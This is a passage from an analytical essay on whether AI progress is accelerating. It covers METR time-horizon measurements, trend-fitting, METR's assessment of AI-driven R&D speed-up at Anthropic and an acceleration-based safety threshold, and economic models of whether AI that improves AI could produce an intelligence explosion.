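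Adjusting for this still leaves the logistic forecast too low. Raising its ceiling by 55%, the largest increase among the re-tested models for which METR lists both figures, gives 5.3 hours, which is at the very bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 and well below the interval for Mythos Preview.

Absolute acceleration hadn't ended in June 2025 either. On the new tasks, the longest horizon grew by about half an hour per month between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November. Over the next ten weeks, up to Opus 4.6, it grew by almost three hours per month. The exact figures are very uncertain, but a sixfold increase in monthly growth is hard to reconcile with shrinking gains.

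METR's long-run exponential did about as badly as the logistic. It doubles roughly every 200 days and gives a horizon of 3.5 hours for April 2026. The two-part model stays close to that exponential until July, so it must also have been far too low, even before its plateau. Ge and colleagues were therefore right that forecasts from this chart are fragile. But the exponential failed because it grew too slowly, so the doubling time may have shortened.

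*Position*, the version of Ge and colleagues' paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, replaces the question in the original title with a statement that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. Its abstract repeats the claim that the inflection point has already passed. They don't seem to have replied publicly to the later measurements.

### Where the measurements run out

One model far above a trend could be a fluke, but other evidence pointed to a similar figure for Mythos Preview. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) used the relationship between models' time horizons and an overall capability score to predict a horizon of 16 hours, a month before METR published its result.

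*Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* applies the same method to Anthropic's capability index. It estimates 15.4 hours for Opus 4.7, 20 hours for Opus 4.8 and 33.8 hours for the launched version of Mythos Preview, which was newer than the one METR tested. These estimates are weaker evidence than direct measurements because they assume that the time horizon will keep rising with the index as it did before. They would therefore miss a slowdown that affected only long tasks.

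METR's tasks can't show whether AI progress is levelling off, because the longest take people about 30 hours and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. If the chart had flattened after Mythos Preview, the most likely explanation would have been that the test had become too easy for new models.

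Longer tasks are difficult to make. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimates that timing people on the existing tasks took several years of researchers' work, and expects the difficulty to grow exponentially with task length. Longer tasks would also be less informative, since most work that takes over 16 hours isn't self-contained. Nguyen and Fithian are similarly doubtful about tasks longer than 30 hours.

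Ge and colleagues' date for reasoning, June 2026, fell just after METR's 228 tasks stopped being useful, so those tasks can't show whether progress slowed then.

### How long should an unexplained trend last?

Even if this S-curve was wrong, a later one could be right. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says the best way to estimate when a trend will end is to understand what causes it. Failing that, he recommends Lindy's law, which says that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so in 2026 the rule implies about seven more years.

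The rule follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. If a seven-year-old trend ends within two years, its whole life is less than nine years, and we are in the last two-ninths of it. A random moment falls in the last two-ninths of any period with a probability of 2/9, or 22%. In general, the chance that a trend of age a ends within t years is:

t/(a + t)

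This equals one half when t = a, so the median is seven years. The average is infinite because the formula gives so much weight to extremely long lifetimes.

The result depends heavily on when the trend began.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Ends within 1 year | Ends within 2 years | Ends within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, when training compute began to grow faster | 16 years | 6% | 11% | 24% |
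| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 13% | 22% | 42% |
| 2024, when reasoning models appeared | 2 years | 33% | 50% | 71% |

There is a good case for dating the current trend from 2024. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. If the trend changed slope then, the current one is only two years old, and the same calculation gives it about a one-half chance of ending within two years. Alexander's figure is 22% mostly because he dates the trend from 2019.

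The rule also doesn't predict which way the trend will change. A sudden speed-up would end the current trend just as a plateau would, and the change in 2024 was a speed-up. So even if 22% is right, the chance of levelling off within two years is lower.

Trends can also end when the rule gives that a low probability. By 2004, processor clock speeds had been growing by about 30% a year for 33 years. The rule would have given a 6% chance that this growth would end within two years, and it ended almost at once. One such case doesn't refute the rule, because outcomes with a 6% chance should happen 6% of the time. Clock speed is also a well-known example because its growth stopped. A proper test would need a large set of trends chosen by someone who didn't know how they ended.

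Alexander thinks that anyone who expects AI to stop short of some level should either explain what will stop it or accept the rule's estimate. Ge and colleagues partly explain this by naming the two sources of progress they expect to run out. But apart from the curve itself, they have no basis for expecting gains from reasoning to run out in 2026.

Known causes should count for more than the age of the trend. For example, the limit on AI's share of world output would probably force spending growth to slow by about 2033, whether the trend began in 2010, 2019 or 2024.

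## Has AI progress sped up, and is it still speeding up?

Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had much longer time horizons than METR's long-run exponential predicted, which suggests that AI progress has sped up. It may have sped up once and then held a faster, steady pace, or it may be speeding up continuously. Forecasts depend heavily on which is right, but the data so far hardly distinguish the two.

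On a line with one trend break, the second derivative is zero before and after the break, so all the acceleration happens on a single date. A parabola fitted to the same data spreads the acceleration over the whole record and continues it into the future. Suppose a score rises by 8.3 points a year for two years and then by 15.5 points a year for two more, roughly as the best ECI score did before and after 2024. The best-fitting parabola stays within 1.4 points of this bent line over the four years, but its annual pace keeps rising by 3.3 points every year.

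| Time after the record ends | Pace on the bent line, points per year | Pace on the parabola, points per year | Gap between the forecasts, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.5 | 18.6 | 0.9 |
| 6 months | 15.5 | 20.2 | 2.9 |
| 2 years | 15.5 | 25.3 | 13.8 |

The uncertainty interval for Gemini 3 Pro's ECI score runs from 151.5 to 158.4. A three-point gap after six months would therefore be hard to notice, but a 14-point gap after two years would be obvious.

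Linear growth on the ECI corresponds roughly to exponential growth in the time horizon, so accelerating growth on the ECI suggests that the horizon's doubling time is getting shorter.

### The break in 2024

Epoch AI looked for a trend break in the best ECI score to date, using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. It fitted two straight lines that meet at the break and tried 5,000 possible dates for it. The best fit put the break on 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

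These figures are imprecise because they rest on only 17 data points. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, the 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times. Two lines scored better than one in 80% to 90% of the resamples, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra parameters.

The estimated date also seems too early. Epoch AI links the break to reasoning models, but the 90% interval for the break ends on 19 August 2024, and OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview, on 12 September. This is probably because Epoch AI required the two lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope, the steeper line has to start early to reach the level after the jump. A jump of about three points in September would be enough to move the apparent break back to April.

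METR's time horizon also began to grow faster in 2024. Epoch AI found that its pace increased by 40% in October of that year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January 2026 update, finds a larger change, from roughly threefold growth a year (doubling about every seven months) to tenfold growth a year (doubling in a little over three and a half months).

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks can't explain this speed-up, and may even have hidden part of it. Horizons should grow unusually fast across that stretch, and the best models crossed most of it between March 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was about 5 minutes, and December 2024, when o1's was 39 minutes. That sevenfold increase took 21 months. The next one, to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, took only 11 months, although it was entirely above that stretch. The estimate for Opus 4.5 is very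 uncertain, but using GPT-5.1-Codex-Max instead still gives a doubling time of five to six months after o1, compared with more than seven before.

### Eight curves compared

Epoch AI's first analysis compared two lines with one line but not with a smooth curve, so it couldn't show whether progress had sped up once or was speeding up continuously. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML. The first was a single straight line, the second was a line with at most one break, and the third was a pair of unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The other five bent upwards, from a very gentle curve to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

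Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to some date, scored its forecasts against later models, then moved the date forward and repeated. This is a stricter test than checking how well a curve matches the data used to fit it.

On the first three measures, the two unconnected lines did best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. In this description, each group improves at a constant rate, and all the acceleration comes from the switch to reasoning models. But several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well on each measure. This is unsurprising because the main comparison used forecasts for only the next six months, when a bent line and a smooth curve are still close together.

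The two-line description also provides no help in predicting the next break. Nobody could have drawn the line for reasoning models before any existed.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in trend. But the difference could also be real, because the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Such tasks are well suited to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

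### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A second trend break may have come in October 2025, at least at Anthropic. METR investigated inside the company and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

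METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes scores for unreleased Anthropic models. METR compared the AECI's slope since October 2025 with its slope before then.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
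| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The main result implies that Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year. Its 95% interval excludes a constant pace, but it covers only the uncertainty within one method. The choice of method adds about as much uncertainty, and if the pace were only 1.1 times as fast, there would be almost no acceleration to explain.

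METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and that other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025, but it is substantially uncertain about this split. It also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human involvement.

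Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its analysis of bottlenecks. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

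METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free access to Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Anthropic withdrew from a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that it withdrew before METR had reached any conclusion on the question.

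### Did Anthropic only catch up?

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers the simpler explanation that the industry's speed-up in 2024 was a speed-up at OpenAI, whose models then led the field for a while. Anthropic's models show no such speed-up in 2024. Their pace of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead.

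On this view, each company sped up only once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic began later than the others. If the whole frontier had doubled its pace in 2024 and again in 2025, it would now be advancing four times as fast as in 2023, but nostalgebraist sees no sign of that. Few people credited the first speed-up to AI assistance, because the coding agents of 2024 weren't good enough. The second looks so similar that it is odd to explain it differently.

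The gap between METR's 1.9 and 1.4 fits this account fairly well. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 143.8 on the ECI, about six points behind GPT-5's 150. Anthropic has recently gained about 29 points a year on the AECI, and dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 15. If the two indices have similar units and Anthropic closed the six-point gap within a year, catching up accounts for six of those 29 points. The remaining 23 are about 1.5 times the earlier pace, close to METR's 1.4 for all developers.

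METR suggests two other reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, which would make the comparison understate its progress.

The timing is a problem for nostalgebraist's explanation, since Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break. The explanation could still be right if Anthropic didn't use reinforcement learning on a large scale until late 2025. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule that out, because a company can shift computing power towards reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster.

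In its account of late 2025, METR also accepts that factors other than AI probably helped to start the acceleration, but it disagrees about why the faster pace has continued. It would help to know how much computing power Anthropic used for each kind of training. METR saw this information but could not publish it. Even one of the rival explanations is redacted, since a passage quoted in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives an Anthropic researcher's preferred interpretation only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

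### Or was it one large model?

Another possibility is that Anthropic's pace never changed, but its scores jumped in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, the first of a new and larger family of models. A jump halfway through a year of data raises the slope of a straight line fitted to that year by one and a half times the height of the jump. A six-point jump would therefore make a steady pace of 15 points a year look like 24, or 1.6 times as fast.

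After a single jump, scores should go back to rising at the old pace, but METR's data on unreleased models indicate that they did not. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. Adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times, the figure Anthropic had published shortly before, to about 1.9 times.

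AI progress may have both jumped and sped up. When dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was still 1.63 times the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect Anthropic's research raised this to 1.69. The jump therefore explains part of METR's 1.9-fold increase in slope, but most of the acceleration remains. These are rough fits to a chart, made with the help of Claude Opus 5.5, and dprkay warns that the error bars are large enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

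### Evidence from OpenAI

If AI assistance has doubled the pace at Anthropic, it should have had some effect at OpenAI, whose models are nearly as good. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that researchers' use of coding tools had grown about tenfold since July, and the amount of code each contributor changed about eightfold. But the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising. Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's data weaken METR's conclusion.

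This is a fair warning against treating lines of code as a measure of progress, but it is weaker evidence that research hasn't sped up. Experiments need computing power, which coding agents don't supply, and researchers could learn more from the same number of experiments if AI helped them choose and analyse them better.

On 24 November, METR published an analysis of OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss is a useful check because it doesn't depend on which benchmarks an index includes. OpenAI's loss had begun to improve faster around March 2026. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks METR should have considered the simple explanation that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model from that period in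 similar terms.

A backlog like this would produce a burst of progress that ends when the backlog runs out, whereas progress should stay fast if AI is doing more of the research. Both explanations fit a few months of fast improvement in 2026, but they predict different rates of progress for 2027.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a different doubt, about the benchmarks themselves. It compares the time horizons that benchmark scores imply with data on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the implied horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not affect the growth rate, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

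If this continues, benchmark progress will have sped up far more than useful work has. Four months is a short period, though, and internal tasks are not a fixed test. As models improve, researchers may give them messier problems, which would make progress look slower than it is.

### Is the pace still rising?

Comparing the pace before and after October 2025 can reveal one change of slope, but not whether the slope has kept rising since. Checking that requires looking for a bend within the latest year of data.

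One year of data is too short to show whether progress is still accelerating. Suppose Anthropic finished a model every month and each AECI score had an independent error of about two points. An analyst could detect continuing acceleration at two standard errors only if the pace rose by about 26 points a year within that year, for example from 16 to 42 points a year. With two years of data, the analyst could detect acceleration if the pace rose each year by about 5 points a year.

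The changes people propose are much smaller than 26. Dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic progressed at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old pace. On the AECI, that would be a rise from about 23 to 30 points a year. If this guess is right, progress is still accelerating, but the acceleration can't be detected in the scores so far.

Published estimates of the speed-up have also been growing. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's estimate in late September was at least 1.5 times, before the figures of 1.7 and 1.9. When new models raise the estimated slope, they must be above the earlier trend line. This is weak evidence of continuing acceleration, because "at least 1.5" was compatible with 1.9.

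Waiting for more data will help only if benchmarks can still measure the newest models, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. The ECI uses a logistic curve, on which going from 97% to 98% on a benchmark counts about as much as going from 50% to 60%. A few badly written questions can therefore shift a very strong model's estimated ability by more than the acceleration an analyst is looking for.

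Dprkay also suspects that indexes like the AECI tend to produce straight lines, because benchmark developers set the difficulty in response to the latest models and companies train their models with the benchmarks in mind. If so, a smooth acceleration in ability could look like a few straight segments with breaks between them.

In METR's 20 November update, Kinniment and colleagues conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR found that some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Strictly exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so the proportional growth rate is not increasing, although this kind of test could easily miss a moderate increase.

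Models were weaker on tasks that require judgement, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, for example. Developers can't easily use reinforcement learning on such tasks, because success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm. Choosing a new research direction is one such task, so a speed-up in coding and mathematics may not carry over to all of AI research.

### A safety threshold based on acceleration

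Anthropic has made a change of pace part of its safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic crosses it when two conditions hold:

1. The company observes or expects overall capabilities to be advancing twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to AI research.
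2. The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating that research, instead of faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

This rule depends on acceleration, the second derivative of progress. Steady progress never crosses the threshold, however fast it is, because its pace doesn't change. For the pace to double, acceleration over time must add as much as the original pace, about 15 points a year on the AECI. After that, the threshold remains crossed even if acceleration falls to zero.

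In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. It was less confident in this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a speed-up of more than two times plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the report's leading indicators.

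In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In its early November filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

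METR's estimate doesn't settle whether the first condition is met, because the threshold of two is well inside the estimate's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is also for well-specified tasks, while the threshold is for overall capabilities. If progress on judgement and other open-ended work has sped up less, the overall figure would be lower.

The second condition requires only that AI is a plausible cause of the speed-up, and on that reading Cotra has a strong case if the pace really has doubled. A stricter reading, that AI alone must have doubled the pace, is much harder to meet. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.7 times the old pace. At the same 80% share, the total would have to reach 2.25 times the old pace for AI alone to have doubled it.

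The rule sensibly includes what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes, because a rate of progress takes time to measure. With monthly scores and two-point errors, a true speed-up of 1.9 times could appear as anything from 1.3 to 2.5 times after six months. Anthropic would probably cross the threshold many months before it had clear proof that its pace had doubled.

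## Can AI that improves AI keep growth accelerating?

If AI already helps Anthropic build better AI, each new model should help more than the last, and progress could keep speeding up by itself. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. Whether growth accelerates depends on which effect is stronger. Economists have a model of technological growth in general that gives an exact condition for acceleration.

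### When does the loop speed up?

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research work AI can do on a fixed set of chips, and let E be the research effort that goes into improving it. With units chosen so that no constant is needed, the growth rate of A is:

g = E^λ·A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when effort increases. If λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is lower. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the same effort produces.

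The economist Charles Jones proposed a model of this kind in 1995 to explain why the economy was growing no faster even though the number of American scientists and engineers doing research had grown about fivefold since 1950. In the model, growth is steady when extra effort offsets the increasing difficulty. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, this happens when λn = βg, so technology grows at λn/β. This exponential growth lasts only as long as the research workforce keeps growing.

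AI changes this because better software can do more research. If AI does all of the research on a fixed set of chips, E is proportional to A, and the model becomes:

g = A^(λ−β)

Differentiating gives:

**g' = (λ − β)g²**

The growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if β is larger. The feedback exponent is k = 1 + λ − β. Kremer's population model had a similar loop but no β, so its growth could only speed up.

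*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates this with a simple example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers make AI software twice as efficient. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, and each further doubling in efficiency doubles the number again. Here λ = 1, and whether progress accelerates depends on how many more papers each doubling needs than the one before.

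| Papers needed for each doubling, relative to the last | β | k | Length of the first four doublings, months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as many | 0.58 | 1.42 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 7.6 months |
| Twice as many | 1 | 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 months |
| 3 times as many | 1.58 | 0.42 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | 19 years |

In the first row, the formula reaches infinity after eight months. Forethought calls the last row a "fizzle" because each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before. But k is still above zero there, so the monthly increases keep getting larger. Absolute acceleration ends only if β exceeds 1 + λ, which here means each doubling needs more than four times as many papers as the last.

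### How quickly do ideas get harder to find?

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that ideas are getting harder to find almost everywhere. Keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while research effort doubled only about four times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings in transistor counts, which implies a β of about 0.2 if λ = 1. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and his co-authors estimated a β of about 3. A closed loop would accelerate with a β of 0.2 and slow down with a β of 3, so the outcome depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find in the field concerned, not just on whether they do.

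For AI software, Forethought uses the ratio r = λ/β, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Growth accelerates if r is above 1. With λ = 1, the feedback exponent is 2 − 1/r.

| Field | Estimate of r | Feedback exponent k, if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (90% interval 0.8 to 2.4) | 1.29 (0.75 to 1.58) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.09 |
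| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 | 1.38 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.71 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | 1.75 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the evidence is thin. The interval for computer vision, the field with the most relevant data, includes 1. The estimate is also based on the number of researchers as a measure of effort, although their average quality may have changed. The figure for algorithms in general is the typical yearly improvement, 28%, divided by a 7% growth rate for programming jobs and computer science degrees, and Forethought itself puts little weight on it.

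Forethought's overall range for AI software is 1 to 4. This is higher than the estimate for computer vision because efficiency measures leave out some progress, such as new abilities and improvements made after the main training run. But researchers' computing power was growing throughout this progress, so Forethought lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a loop that runs on a fixed set of chips.

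These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and the resulting range, 0.5 to 2, extends a factor of two either side of the dividing line at r = 1. Growth would be strongly hyperbolic at r = 2, while at r = 0.5, k is zero and software would improve by the same absolute amount each month.

A slowing loop could still be very fast at first. Forethought estimates that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months, and that full automation might cut this to a month or two, because the chips that train a leading model could run a huge number of copies of it. Suppose the first doubling takes one month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in ten months even though its growth rate keeps falling. If r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the formula reaches infinity in less than three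 months.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

AI does not yet improve AI on its own, since people still direct the research. Cotra estimates in three steps how much AI must already be contributing if METR is right that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled.

The first step is to separate algorithms from computing power. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, any faster growth in effective compute must come from algorithms. If algorithms used to supply a share s of the growth, they must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast as before to double the total growth rate. That is 3 times as fast if they supplied half, and 2.5 times if they supplied two-thirds. Because METR attributes only part of the acceleration to AI, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Kaplan's statement that algorithms have dominated recent progress suggests a value towards the lower end.

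The second step separates researchers' labour from the computing power they use for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each. Labour then has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.

This step depends on how much computing power was available for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a similar model, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If algorithmic progress is 2.5 times as fast and computing power for experiments has followed its old trend, labour must have increased by a factor of 5.3. If experiments had twice as much computing power as the old trend implied, labour must have increased by a factor of only 3.

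Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its computing power for research once AI made its researchers more productive. Allowing for the added computing power reduces the share of the acceleration due to AI from METR's 80% to less than half. METR found that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration, but computing power for experiments is separate and could still have contributed. If Anthropic bought more computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, though, AI was still an indirect cause.

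The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that moves faster uses up the easy improvements faster, so labour has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10 times, but warns that it could be much higher or lower.

This adjustment may be too small. Suppose algorithms used to improve threefold a year, β is 0.7, and labour and computing power matter equally. Six months at 2.5 times the old pace would then roughly triple the labour required, from 4–9 times to about 13–29 times. If that increase seems implausibly large, either ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than a β of 0.7 implies, or something other than AI contributed more to the speed-up.

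Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report an increase of about 12 times, close to the calculated figure. These reports are weak support, because researchers have probably overestimated such effects before. In spring 2026, according to Todd, Anthropic's staff put the increase from Mythos Preview at 4 times, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated 1.6. If staff are overestimating by the same factor now, the true figure is about 5. In Cotra's model, that would still make algorithmic progress a little over twice as fast, so the estimate of doubled progress could be right even if the tenfold figure is too high.

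A tenfold increase here means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day. This is worth much more than hiring ten times as many people, who would get in one another's way. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up however many people it hired.

Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the estimate of tenfold labour only measures how much AI helps now, so it doesn't show that the acceleration will compound. That depends on whether AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

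### What if experiments run short?

AI can write code and plan experiments, but the experiments still have to run on chips. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that faster researchers will wait longer for computing power. The post offers no data, but the argument is plausible without it.

Its strength depends on how well labour can replace computing power. In Cotra's model, more labour always helps, although with diminishing returns. In other models, progress approaches a maximum speed set by the available computing power. The table compares Cotra's model with two of these. Unlimited labour could make algorithmic progress at most 5 times as fast in one and at most twice as fast in the other.

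| Research labour | Cotra's model | Maximum of 5 | Maximum of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 times | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If AI has already made algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast, the last column is wrong or close to it. But the second and third columns are nearly the same up to a tenfold increase in labour and differ greatly only after that, so we can infer little from the data so far about where the limit is. The same is true of an S-curve far below its ceiling.

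If computing power is fixed, it limits how fast research can go, which would eventually end proportional acceleration. Once labour is abundant, adding more no longer increases research effort, but ideas keep getting harder to find, so the growth rate falls. If computing power keeps growing at a steady rate, it takes the place of the workforce in Jones's model, and growth eventually becomes exponential.

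Forethought gives several reasons why a shortage of chips might matter less than this. With better algorithms, experiments need less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. AI could also design better experiments, catch bugs before they waste computing time, and stop failed runs early. Researchers can also predict the results of large experiments from small ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power.

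The last point is weaker for algorithms that work well only in large training runs, which is one reason Forethought lowers its range for r.

Training time could also hold progress back. If every new model needs two months of training, there can be only six generations a year, however quickly AI finds improvements. If each generation improves by the same factor, growth is at most exponential. Forethought replies that developers can use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 20% less time than the one before, infinitely many runs fit into ten months, so training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

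### What METR's findings change

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the loop into three stages. A more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable.

Each stage has its own exponent. Suppose labour is proportional to A^a and total effort to labour^b, so that effort is proportional to A^(ab). With λ = 1, growth accelerates if:

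ab/β > 1

The strength of the loop is therefore the product of the three stages, a, b and 1/β. If a = 1, b = 0.55 and β = 0.5, the product is 1.1 and growth speeds up slightly. If a shortage of computing power lowers b to 0.4, the product is 0.8 and growth slows down.

Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence about the first stage, because a moderate rise in capability recently produced a large increase in labour. They are weaker evidence about the second stage. A doubled pace rules out the view, which Davidson says some economists have held, that progress can't speed up at all without more computing power, but a shortage of computing power could still limit progress later. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this.

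Davidson also thinks the third stage looks slightly stronger, since some of the faster progress came from reinforcement learning rather than extra effort. Someone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should raise their estimate for this stage instead, because ordinary research must then have produced more progress than expected. So the findings are relevant even if Tadepalli is right about computing power.

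In an intelligence explosion, progress keeps accelerating after AI has fully automated AI research. Davidson considers METR's findings moderate evidence for one, but says it "still could go either way". The findings are much stronger evidence that full automation will come soon. Even without further acceleration, Davidson expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

### Forecasts in which each doubling is shorter

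Forecasters can also assume acceleration without modelling how research produces it. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence within a few years. In one of the curves in the forecast behind it, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes seven months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The next three take 6.3, 5.7 and 5.1 months, and infinitely many doublings take 7/0.1, or 70 months, in total. This corresponds to a feedback exponent k of about 1.15.

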